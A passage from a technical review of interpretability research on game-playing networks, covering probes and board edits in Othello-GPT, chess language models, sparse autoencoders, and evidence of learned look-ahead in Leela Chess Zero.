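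Garg's linear probe for black, white and empty scores 0.745, which gives

U = (0.745 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) ≈ −0.3

The figure is −0.30 with the unrounded floor. This means that a classifier given only where each player had placed discs, with no account of flips, would do better than the probe. The floor comes from a more powerful kind of classifier than the probe, but a linear classifier given the same description still scores 0.76. By contrast, the linear probe for mine, theirs and empty scores 0.986 against a floor of 0.81, recovering 92% of the gap.

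Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white recovers only 45%, but this is probably too low. The probe was trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work. It scored 89.2%, while the nonlinear probes in Nanda and colleagues' comparison reached 98.7%. With the same floor, that higher score would put U above 0.9.

So this objection rules out the black/white linear probes, which researchers had already abandoned, but not the mine/theirs result. However, a floor that estimated flips by rough rules of thumb would be higher, and every U would fall. That matters because the network itself may estimate flips this way.

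### Many local rules

Othello-GPT has to work out the effects of many moves in parallel. A person would replay the game one move at a time, but Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board once per move would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and the network has eight.

Work from 2024, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* summarises and extends, found individual neurons that follow local rules. Roughly, one early neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if a player has just put a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, regardless of who owns those two discs. If B4 already belonged to the player who moved, the move flips nothing in that row, but the neuron still pushes an enemy disc on C4 towards "theirs". Other neurons have to outweigh this mistake. The researchers' best guess was that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics",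 meaning many independent rules of this sort and no single procedure for updating the board.

The 2025 paper automated the search for such neurons. For each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree, at most four yes-or-no questions deep, to predict its activation from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. The paths that end in high activation can be written as rules, such as "C3 is empty, D3 is theirs and E3 is mine", which is one of the patterns that make C3 a legal move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

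To check that these neurons do what their rules describe, the researchers picked two patterns that make the same move legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row, and set the neurons for one pattern to zero. They then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal (targets) with positions where only the other one did (controls). Excluding the squares around the centre, where the results were poorer, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of targets and 0.76% of controls, so the neurons are clearly selective. But even with a looser threshold of 10%, the probability fell that far in only 34.4% of targets (and 7.9% of controls), which means the network must have other ways of arriving at the same move.

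Whether local rules are evidence against a model of the board depends on which layers they are in. The neurons in layers 5 and 6 respond to the contents of squares and promote moves, so they convert a board into its legal moves, a step that any network using a board would need. The rules in earlier layers help compute the board. Both are compatible with the finding that an experimenter can change a square in the network's representation of the board and get the right moves, but they conflict with the idea that the network learned one compact procedure for turning over discs and applies it everywhere. Even that conclusion calls for some caution, because an ordinary Othello program would also look like many local checks if all its steps ran at once.

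### Legal moves that appear before the board

If Othello-GPT first computed the board and then read the legal moves from it, the complete board should be present at an earlier layer than the correct moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues found two layers for each position: the earliest at which their linear probe read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest at which the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. They got each layer's predictions by applying the network's final output step directly to that layer's activations.

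From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves sometimes came before the whole board, and increasingly often towards the end of the game. Finding the legal moves doesn't require the whole board, so Nanda and colleagues repeated the comparison with 90% of the squares, and then with only the squares that make each legal move legal. The legal moves still often came first.

Late in the game, few squares are empty, and each is increasingly likely to be a legal move. A simpler rule, perhaps one based on whether a square is empty and what surrounds it, may then be good enough. The probes also become less accurate late in the game. It is unclear whether the network stops short of computing the full board because shortcuts make this unnecessary, or whether it learned the shortcuts because it could not reliably compute the full board.

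Edits to the board still work in these positions, however, leaving an average of only 0.112 errors. They would fail if a shortcut that ignored the board settled the final answer. The early layers may produce a rough prediction that later layers correct using the board. Or the shortcut may itself use some of the square variables, which the edit also changes because it acts on every layer. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits for predicting moves, but the edits don't show how the work is divided among them. A better test of whether the network depends on the board information would be to remove it late in the game and check whether the predictions stay legal.

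### What the network generalises from

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) address the question without looking inside the network. They use a test they call an inductive bias probe, which is based on the following idea. If a network's understanding of Othello is based on boards, it should treat two sequences of moves that lead to the same board alike when it learns something new from a few examples.

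1. Assign every board a label, 0 or 1, at random. Sequences that lead to the same board share its label.
2. Train the network further on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Let m(x) be the label that the retrained network predicts for sequence x. One score measures whether the network respects the board: the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to the same board. The other measures whether the network distinguishes boards: the probability that m(x) ≠ m(x′) when x and x′ lead to different boards. Both are averages over the 100 rounds, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

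Vafa and colleagues trained their own networks for this instead of using the original Othello-GPT. Their transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.703 for treating equal boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. The same architecture with no training on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843. By these measures, learning to predict moves did not improve the first ability and worsened the second.

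The network may group boards by their legal next moves, since these are all it needs for its original task. This would explain why the distinguishing score was lower for different boards with the same legal moves (0.458) than for boards with different legal moves (0.625). Similarly, networks retrained to output the entire board often predicted a wrong board that still had exactly the right set of legal moves.

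The network seems to group boards by their legal moves, but this explains little of its low score. If it sorted boards purely by legal moves, it would score close to 1 on pairs whose legal moves differ, but it scored 0.625. Its score over all pairs of different boards was nearly identical, so pairs with the same legal moves must have been rare.

The test also used a narrow set of sequences. Vafa and colleagues drew them all from 210 openings that reach the same board after ten moves, so that a network couldn't succeed merely by recognising reordered moves. Boards so early in the game differ in only a few squares. If a network represents each square along its own direction, such boards have similar activation vectors, and a network retrained on 100 examples will tend to give them similar labels. Some of the confusion between boards may therefore come from the same square-by-square coding that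 makes edits possible. That coding doesn't explain the score of 0.703, though. If the predictions depended only on the board, sequences that lead to the same board would get the same label, so the order of the moves must also have influenced the predictions.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the network does model the board. Vafa and colleagues also retrained the networks to answer three questions after every move of a game. Earlier training on move prediction raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on whether the board has more black or white discs, from 85.5% to 96.5% on whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and from 96.7% to 99.6% on whether Black has more discs along the edges. Answering the first question requires knowing the colour of every disc, including many that do not affect the next move. The network had evidently learned more about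 the board than which moves it allows, even if it did not generalise from whole boards when trained on only 100 random labels.

### The championship network

The evidence for a model of the board is weaker in the network trained on championship games. Cao and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which this network predicted a move after one opening but did not predict it after another opening that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not fail in these ways.

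A shortage of training games is at least as plausible a cause of the illegal moves as the use of expert games. Strong players reach only a small part of the positions that the rules allow, so a model may be able to predict their moves from regularities of good play alone. But in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that random games did not give lower error rates unless there were far more of them. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, both from scratch and from pretrained versions. With the full championship set of about 133,000 games, between 3.3% and 13.7% of top predictions were illegal. With 200,000 random games the rate was higher, 13.6% to 45.0%, and with the full set of nearly 24 million it fell below 0.1% for every model. The models trained on championship games and those trained on random games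 were tested on different games, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Still, they give little reason to think that expert games are worse training material than the same number of random ones.

### Evidence for a shared board

Yuan and Søgaard mainly wanted to test for a model of the board without training probes. They fed the same games to two networks, learned a linear map from one network's last-layer activations to the other's, and measured how similar the activations were after mapping. For networks trained on random games, the cosine similarity ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%, depending on the pair and the method. In example positions, the square whose vector was closest to the predicted move's vector was next to that move on the board. Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models learn the layout of the board, and they consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier probes provided.

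This study's evidence seems weaker. The networks it compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and after that many random games their top predictions were still illegal 23.7% to 37.8% of the time. Two networks could have similar activations because both represent the latest move and the stage of the game. Learning which squares are neighbours is also different from tracking what is on them, and the study did not probe or edit individual squares. It does show that many architectures can learn near-perfect legal play from moves alone.

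MetaOthello provides better evidence. In the networks that Chawla and colleagues trained on two games at once, probe vectors for one game also edit boards in the other. If the networks had only shortcuts from the move record to the legal moves, we would have no reason to expect this to work.

Their most informative pair of games is Othello and a variant in which only the two end discs of a trapped line turn over. Both games have the same rule for legal moves, so the same sequence of moves can be valid in both but lead to different boards. A small circuit in layers 4 and 5 marks the squares where the two boards differ and determines which game's rules the model uses for its prediction.

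Chawla and colleagues tested the circuit on records that were still valid in both games, comparing the probabilities the network gave to next moves that only one game allowed. Ordinary Othello's share of the probability on these moves was 0.48. Pushing the circuit's activations one way raised this share to 0.68, and pushing them the other way cut it to 0.01. Doing the same to another attention head in layer 5 had no effect. When they disabled the circuit, valid moves still received 96.4% of the total probability, down from 99.9%, so most of the network's play does not depend on the circuit.

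In another experiment, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. Probe vectors for the two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, but a single rotation per layer raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors aligned the same way. The network had apparently learned the same structure twice, regardless of which token stood for which square.

The two games shared less of the network's representation when the second was a variant in which trapped discs vanish. Records valid in both games were extremely rare beyond the first dozen moves. On such records, the layer-5 probe for ordinary Othello was about 99% accurate, while the probe for the variant was only 67% accurate. In effect, the network represented one board accurately while its representation of the other degraded. All these results come from one size of network trained on equal mixtures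 of two games, and the board edits acted on all eight layers at once, which may hide differences between layers.

### Detecting illegal moves

A model of Othello should also include the rules for how one board follows from another. Cao and colleagues looked for signs of these rules by giving Othello-GPT game records that contained an illegal move, which was absent from its training data. The move was on an occupied square, on an empty square where it trapped no discs, or on a square where only the opponent could have played.

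A linear probe on the activations after layer 5 told legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. This means that if we pick one legal and one illegal move at random, the illegal one gets the higher "illegal" score 94% of the time. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activation vector travels from one move to the next,

d = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖,

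and looks for steps that are shorter than usual at that stage of the game. Illegal moves tend to produce them, perhaps because such moves usually turn over no discs. This detector's AUROC was about 0.68. It rose to about 0.75 when Cao and colleagues measured the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation vector by a small number of active features. The overlap is considerable. At the threshold they chose for the raw activations, 37% of legal moves also set off the detector.

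Moves on occupied squares were the hardest to detect with either method, which is odd if the network checks moves against the rules. Such a move repeats a token already on the record (unless it is on one of the four centre squares, which have no token), so spotting it doesn't require computing flips. Garg's argument about floors applies here too, since a classifier given only the list of occupied squares could catch all these violations. Cao and colleagues leave the causal question to future work. The probe can't show whether pushing the activations along the "illegal" direction would change the network's later predictions, or whether the direction is a by-product with no effect on later computation.

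In a network trained on millions of random games, the contents of individual squares can be decoded much more accurately than disc placement alone would allow, and setting them has the predicted effect, even late in the game. The stronger claim, that the network finds legal moves only through this representation of the board and builds on it to learn new tasks, has less support, and the evidence from late positions and small training sets counts against it.

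## Chess models trained on game records: deleting a piece and finding pieces without labels

The board was harder to read from the Othello network trained on championship games than from the one trained on random games, which raised the question of whether such representations appear only with large artificial datasets. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that there had been too few human games. Chess was a good test because billions of human games are available online.

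Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million Lichess games, about 120 times the size of the championship Othello set. Each game was a string of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks learned to predict it one character at a time, without being given the board position. "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3 but doesn't give its starting square, so a network has to work that out from earlier moves. The 8-layer network made legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer network did so 99.8% of the time. Memorised games don't explain this, since in a random sample of 100 games, none still matched a training game by the tenth turn.

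A chess square can be empty or hold one of 12 pieces (six kinds in two colours), so each square's probe gives 13 scores. The chess networks code pieces as "mine" and "yours", as in Othello, so Karvonen trained one set of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer network and 99.1% in the 8-layer one, compared with about 75% for untrained networks.

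That floor is high because at least half the board is always empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time. The F1 score for a single kind of piece is more informative. It combines precision P (the share of "bishop" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of bishops that the probe finds):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

For bishops, F1 was about 0.48 in the untrained networks and at least 0.985 in the trained ones.

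### Deleting the piece that is about to move

Suppose the network is about to move its pawn from c2 to c3. Karvonen's edit removes that pawn.

1. Take the probe's vector for "my pawn" on c2.
2. Subtract a multiple of it from the residual stream at several layers, leaving the text of the game unchanged.
3. Sample five moves from the edited network.
4. Check whether they are legal on a board without the c2 pawn.

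Karvonen did this in 5,000 positions. The table gives the percentage of legal moves.

| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, unedited | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, unedited | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |

The unedited baseline is low because the network usually predicts a move by the missing piece. The test is more lenient than the one for Othello, so the rise to 92% is less impressive than the low baseline makes it look. An edit that only stopped the network from predicting moves by its most likely piece would also score well, since nearly all its other candidate moves are legal anyway.

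The column for the real board helps to rule this out. In the 16-layer network, 92.0% of moves after the edit were legal with the piece removed, but only 85.4% were legal on the real board, where the piece remains. So at least 6.6% of the moves, such as a queen moving to the vacated c2, were legal only with the piece gone, and at least 8.6% were in the 8-layer network. The unedited networks almost never play such moves, so the edit must have done more than block one piece.

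About 8% of the 16-layer network's moves were still illegal on the altered board. The strength of the edit explains some of these illegal moves. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths in each position and kept one that worked, about 98% of moves were legal. This is an upper limit because it uses the outcome to choose the edit. Deleting the c2 pawn also made the probe's output for the other pawns less distinct, perhaps because the vectors for pawns on different squares overlap.

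As in Othello, the effect of an edit depends on the layer. Editing only the fifth of the network's eight layers resulted in 85.5% legal moves, compared with 42.5% for the last layer, which is hardly better than no edit. Editing only the first layer resulted in 7.7%, far below the no-edit baseline, so an edit there mostly did damage.

### Changing a player's skill

Karvonen's networks also represent player skill, which is not part of the board state. Weak and strong players make different moves, so estimating a player's skill helps to predict the next move. A linear probe on the 16-layer network could tell players with Lichess Elo ratings (a measure of playing strength) below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

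To edit this variable, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, and used the difference as a skill vector. The edited 16-layer network then played Stockfish, a chess program, at its lowest level. From the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it lowered the rate to 11.9%. When games began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, so the unedited network was probably predicting the moves of weak players, and the edit partly reversed this.

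Unlike a pawn on c2, skill belongs to a player, comes in degrees and has no effect on which moves are legal. Karvonen added the skill vector at every character of the game and needed thousands of games to measure the result, whereas the rules determine which moves should be legal as soon as a pawn is removed. The win rate is also weaker evidence of what exactly the edit changed, because anything that led to better moves would have raised it.

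### Half a million more edits

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested deletion on a much larger scale. They trained a 12-layer network on 94 million Lichess games, in a notation that names the start and end square of every move (b1c3). Their edit adds

η‖LayerNorm(h)‖ · u/‖u‖

to the activation vector h. Here u is the negative of the probe's vector for the piece, LayerNorm is the network's usual rescaling of h, and η sets the strength. They scored each edit by the share of the network's probability that went to legal continuations.

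The unedited network scored 41.0% when judged against the board with the piece removed, and the edited network scored 88.8%. Edits using random vectors of the same length left the network's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vectors. This is good evidence that the direction of the edit matters, not just its size.

A third kind of edit used the network's own activations from six tokens later in the game. The score fell to 55.0% on the current board and reached only 62.0% on the later one. Davis and colleagues call this a patch, but they added the later vector to the current one instead of replacing the current one. This mixed two positions, so the result provides little evidence about standard activation patching.

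Their score is lenient in the same way as Karvonen's, but one of their examples is more convincing. After 1.e4 d5, the network put 75.8% of its probability on capturing the d5 pawn with the e4 pawn. They then edited only Black's pawns, moving one from d5 back to d7 and another from e7 to e5. On that board the e4 pawn is blocked and has nothing to capture. The probability of moving it fell to almost zero, and the probability of moving the d2 pawn rose to 76%. The edit did not change the e4 pawn, so the network must have computed the effect on that pawn from the changed squares.

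The right strength depends on the stage of the game. In Davis and Sukthankar (2025), *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, the best value at move x was roughly

η = 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ,

which is about 0.56 at the first move and close to 0.3 after a few more. With a suitable strength, deletions after the first move scored 92%, but the workable range was narrow. The later study used 0.5 throughout, which may be one reason for its lower score.

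Davis and colleagues also compared activations from different games that had reached the same position. In the last layer, the average cosine similarity was 0.70 higher for these activations than for activations from unrelated positions. This suggests that the network represents the position itself and not just the moves that led to it. However, games that reach the same position also tend to share many moves, and a comparison with unrelated positions does not separate the effect of the position from the effect of the shared moves.

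### Whether the network uses the board that the probe reads

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They trained 24 chess networks and had each play Black against an opponent that chose legal moves designed to provoke an illegal reply. One network was trained on the same 16 million Lichess games as Karvonen's. When the opponent looked for moves after which this network gave high probability to an illegal reply, the opponent provoked one in about 39% of games. This rose to 86% when games began with 30 random moves by each player.

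A second opponent instead chose moves that made the board probe's reading as wrong as possible. If the network's replies depended on that reading, this opponent should have provoked many illegal replies. It provoked one in only about 6% of games, compared with 11% for an opponent playing at random. Of those illegal replies, only 19% would have been legal on the board as the probe read it. Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which small changes to the activations would most improve the probe's reading and which would most improve the next-token prediction, and found that the two directions were almost perpendicular.

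Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board states they extracted have little causal role in most of their networks. But their probes read the last layer, where Karvonen's edits also had no effect. By that layer, a network may already have used the board to choose a move, and the remaining board information could be readable without having any further effect. Two arbitrary directions in a 768-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. The results therefore don't rule out successful edits in the middle layers, which they did not try. The results do show that a 99.8% legal-move rate is a poor guide to play in unusual positions.

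### Looking for pieces without labels

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to describe each activation vector x as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ.

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature. The number fᵢ(x) is zero when the feature is inactive and positive when it is active, and b is a constant vector. The standard version computes f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W and c are learned, and minimises

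‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σ fᵢ(x),

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The second term penalises active features, so the autoencoder has to find a short description. The hope is that the shortest descriptions use meaningful parts, such as one feature for a knight on f3.

Board games are a good place to check this because researchers know what the features should include. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on a chess network and more than 500 on Othello-GPT. Each autoencoder had 4,096 or 8,192 features for activation vectors of 512 numbers. They also introduced two scores.

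- *Coverage* takes each fact about the board, such as "my knight is on f3", finds the single feature that detects it best, and averages the F1 scores of these features over all the facts.
- *Board reconstruction* first collects every feature that indicates some fact with at least 95% precision. It then assembles the board on new games from whichever of these features are active, and computes F1 for the result.

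The best scores were as follows.

| Method | Coverage: chess | Coverage: Othello | Reconstruction: chess | Reconstruction: Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

We would expect high reconstruction with low coverage if the autoencoder splits one fact among several features. Suppose one feature is active when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4, and another when there is a knight on f3 and no pawn on e4. One of the two is always active when the knight is there, so reconstruction is perfect. But if the two cases are equally common, each feature is active for only half of the knights. With n equally common cases, each feature has precision 1 and recall 1/n, so its F1 is 2/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two cases and 0.5 for three.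 Deleting the knight is awkward with such a dictionary, because the right feature to switch off depends on the rest of the position.

Some features correspond to things that a list of pieces and their squares would not include. One was active when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board. Finding such features is the main attraction of the method, although the two scores cover only facts that the researchers listed.

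An earlier test on Othello went much worse. An autoencoder with 1,024 features recovered only 9 of the 180 board features that linear probes could find, and all nine detected whether a square was empty, which doesn't require tracking flips. Changing the autoencoder and using an earlier layer raised the number to 33. The Othello network in that test was also weak, since it had trained on far fewer games than the original and made illegal predictions about 5% of the time.

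More recent designs have not closed the gap. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues compared eight types of autoencoder on Othello-GPT, choosing versions with similar numbers of active features (184 to 260 out of 8,192). Reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so the design matters a great deal, but the best result was no better than in 2024. Across a wider range of settings, coverage peaked at about 0.5.

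That coverage figure understates the autoencoders' performance. Cao and colleagues point out that the scoring code ignores empty squares but divides by all 192 combinations of square and content, so the score cannot exceed 128/192, or 0.667, and a score of 0.5 is about 75% of the maximum. They kept the uncorrected figures for comparison with the 2024 results, so the earlier 0.52 for Othello probably has the same maximum. The linear probe's 0.99 exceeds that maximum, so it must have been calculated differently, and the true gap in coverage is probably smaller than the table shows.

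*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) concludes that on Othello-GPT, autoencoders separate the parts of a representation better than linear probes, which mainly detect what is useful for classification. For editing, however, ordinary probes worked better in Davis and colleagues' chess experiments. They trained an autoencoder on each layer of their network and used it to make deletion vectors in two ways. In the first, they trained a probe on the autoencoder's features and converted its weights back into a direction in the activations. In the second, they took the difference between the average features with and without the piece. Both scored only slightly above the unedited baseline of 41.0%, while ordinary probe vectors had reached 88.8%.

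Davis and colleagues blame the lack of labels, which lets the autoencoder combine unrelated pieces in one feature whenever that makes the description shorter. Their settings may have encouraged this. On average only about 14 features were active at once, fewer than the number of pieces on the board for most of a game, so the autoencoder could not have used a separate feature for each piece.

Davis and colleagues also did not test an important control for the second method, which is the difference of averages computed directly from the activations. Its result should be similar to the autoencoder's, because the autoencoder's reconstructions were close to the original activations (average cosine similarity 0.97). The direct version might have failed too, because the difference would partly reflect the stage of the game. For example, positions with a bishop still on its starting square come mostly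 from early in the game.

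## Leela Chess Zero: squares that carry future moves

The chess and Othello networks described so far received only a record of moves, so finding a board inside them was informative. A chess engine's network receives the board itself, with every piece marked on its square, so reading a knight on f3 from its activations would show very little. It is more interesting to find what the network computes about the pieces, such as which ones are in danger and, above all, where they will move next. A piece's future move is a plan variable, and researchers have looked for such variables in chess mainly in the engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela).

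### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which combines a neural network with tree search. The network outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of the game's result (the value). AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether its network still computes the concepts human players use.

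They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Some of their concepts came from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, and they wrote 116 more. For each concept and layer, they trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that made it use few of the layer's 16,384 activations. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw input and on random target values.

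Halfway through the trained network's 20 layers, a probe explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score. Another probe predicted whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and its accuracy rose throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead without tree search. In all 12 positions where the predicted score was far more favourable to White than Stockfish's, White could take Black's queen. AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for such captures, which Stockfish's evaluation can leave out because its search handles them.

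McGrath and colleagues measured correlations and did not edit any concept. They explain that the rules of chess tie concepts together. If a queen is pinned to its king, for instance, we can't make the queen safe by moving it without putting the king in check. Editing the activations directly would avoid this problem, but they feared that it would push the network far outside its normal range. (Later work on AlphaZero, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), extracted concepts that seemed new to human chess and had four grandmasters study them.)

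Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, combined probes with tests of play in an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex. In this game, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Two pieces form a "bridge" if either of two empty cells would connect them, so the opponent can't block the connection in one move. They probed for nine such patterns. Their control probes used boards with the cells shuffled in a fixed way, which keeps the information but destroys the geometry. To test play, they built positions that the agent would lose unless it used a given pattern correctly.

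By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help to connect pieces. It was worse at avoiding "dead" cells, which can't affect the result, and still wasted moves on them in about a quarter of the tests. During training, its play started to improve before probe accuracy did, which suggests that the tree search discovered the patterns first and the network then learned them from the search. Lovering and colleagues did not test whether a misread pattern leads to a mistake in play. Both studies show that concepts are readable, and the Hex study also shows that the agent can act on them, but neither study edits a concept's representation to test whether play changes.

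### Leela's network without its search

Most of the work on Leela uses a version called T82, a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 109 million parameters. It has one token for each of the 64 squares, so every square has its own activation vector of 768 numbers at every layer. Attention can carry information between any two squares. The final score of a move depends only on the vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square).

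Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, guessed that the network similarly stores information about future moves, such as a later rook move, on the squares of those moves. They tested the network without the engine's tree search, as did the later studies below. The network computes move probabilities from one position in a single pass, so any look-ahead has to happen within its 15 layers. Even so, a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess without search.

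There is a reason to expect look-ahead in such a network. T82 learned to predict the results of tree searches by an earlier network, so it had to compress into one pass what the search had found by trying out moves. (That search applied the real rules of chess, unlike the search over learned states in MuZero.)

### Choosing puzzles and altering them

Many chess moves don't require looking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of play. They kept a puzzle only if a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the player's moves in that line a probability of at most 10%, while Leela gave each of them at least 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, which left about 22,500 puzzles.

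In one of them, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. Following Jenner and colleagues, we count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter for its decision to move the knight, even though h4 has no part in that move.

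Activation patching needs a second position that differs from the first in a way that matters for the plan. Jenner and colleagues automated the search for such a position.

1. They generated a few hundred variants of the puzzle, each with one pawn added, one pawn removed, or one other piece moved to an empty square.
2. They kept the variants in which Leela's probability for the original winning move fell below 10%.
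3. They discarded variants that also made the move look clearly worse to the weaker network, and ones that improved the player's position overall.
4. From the rest, they chose the variant that changed the weaker network's move probabilities least.

The variant therefore spoils the winning move for a reason that the stronger network detects and the weaker one mostly misses. In the example, the change is on h6, which is on the same file as the rook's final square.

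### Patching one square at a time

Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the original puzzle and replaced one square's vector at one layer with the vector from the altered position. They measured the effect as the drop in the winning move's log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

In the example, the early layers were most sensitive to patches on h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. h4 became important in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers, because the network computes the score of the knight move partly from g6. The averages over all puzzles followed the same pattern. After layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduced the log odds by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%.

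For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. Choosing the largest each time favours the comparison squares, but the average was still only 0.55. That would lower a probability of 50% to about 37%.

These patches show that the network's choice depends on information stored on h4, but not that this information is "my rook will go to h4", since the patch replaces everything stored there at once. Two other experiments make this interpretation more plausible by following the information from square to square.

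In the first experiment, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head and found that one, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any other. This head often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square (from h4 to g6 in the example). Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting only the entry that links these two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting all 4,095 others to zero. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the network must have other ways to use the information.

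The second experiment examined the consequences of the third move. Of the network's 360 heads, 78 have attention patterns that resemble the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, except to the square the rook came from. The network could still compute the move itself, but it could not use these heads to compute what the rook would attack afterwards. In 60% of the puzzles with longer lines, the log odds of the first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

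### Reading the move two turns ahead

The probe for the third move has the same form as an attention head. Given the first move's target square, g6 in the example, it assigns every square y the score

(Uh_y)·(Vh_g6),

where h_y is the vector of square y, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce a vector from 768 numbers to 32. The square with the highest score is the probe's guess for where the third move will land. A second probe of the same form then guesses which square the piece comes from. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights.

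The selection of puzzles helps explain why accuracy could be so high, since Leela solves all of them and each has a forced line. The network with random weights is also a weak control, because it computes nothing about chess. Probing the weaker chess network would have been a better control, because it would have shown how well a probe can predict the third move from simpler facts, such as which squares a rook could give check from.

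In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering. This usually happens because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. In the remaining puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker and the single connection in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other 4,095 connections combined, so the strongest evidence for look-ahead comes from sacrifices.

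### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated these experiments on the same network with longer lines and sorted the puzzles by the pattern of their target squares. The pattern gives each move the number of its target square, with squares numbered in the order they first appear. The example above has the pattern 112 because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. If all three moves land on different squares, the pattern is 123.

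Patching the fifth move's target square had an effect in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect varied widely. It was strong for the pattern 11223, in which the opponent twice moves to the square the player just moved to, and the fifth move goes somewhere new. It was almost absent for 11233, in which the fifth move lands where the opponent just moved. For the seventh move (the player's fourth), patching had a small effect, and a probe was only slightly more accurate on Leela than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the network looks about this far ahead.

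L12H12 responds to similar patterns wherever they occur in a line. It carries information back from the fifth move's square in 11223, much as it does from the third move's square in 112. One pattern, 12334, didn't fit the rule. The head's behavior could reflect a general procedure that the network applies several times, or a learned response to a sacrifice, a capture and a follow-up. Cruz doesn't claim to distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

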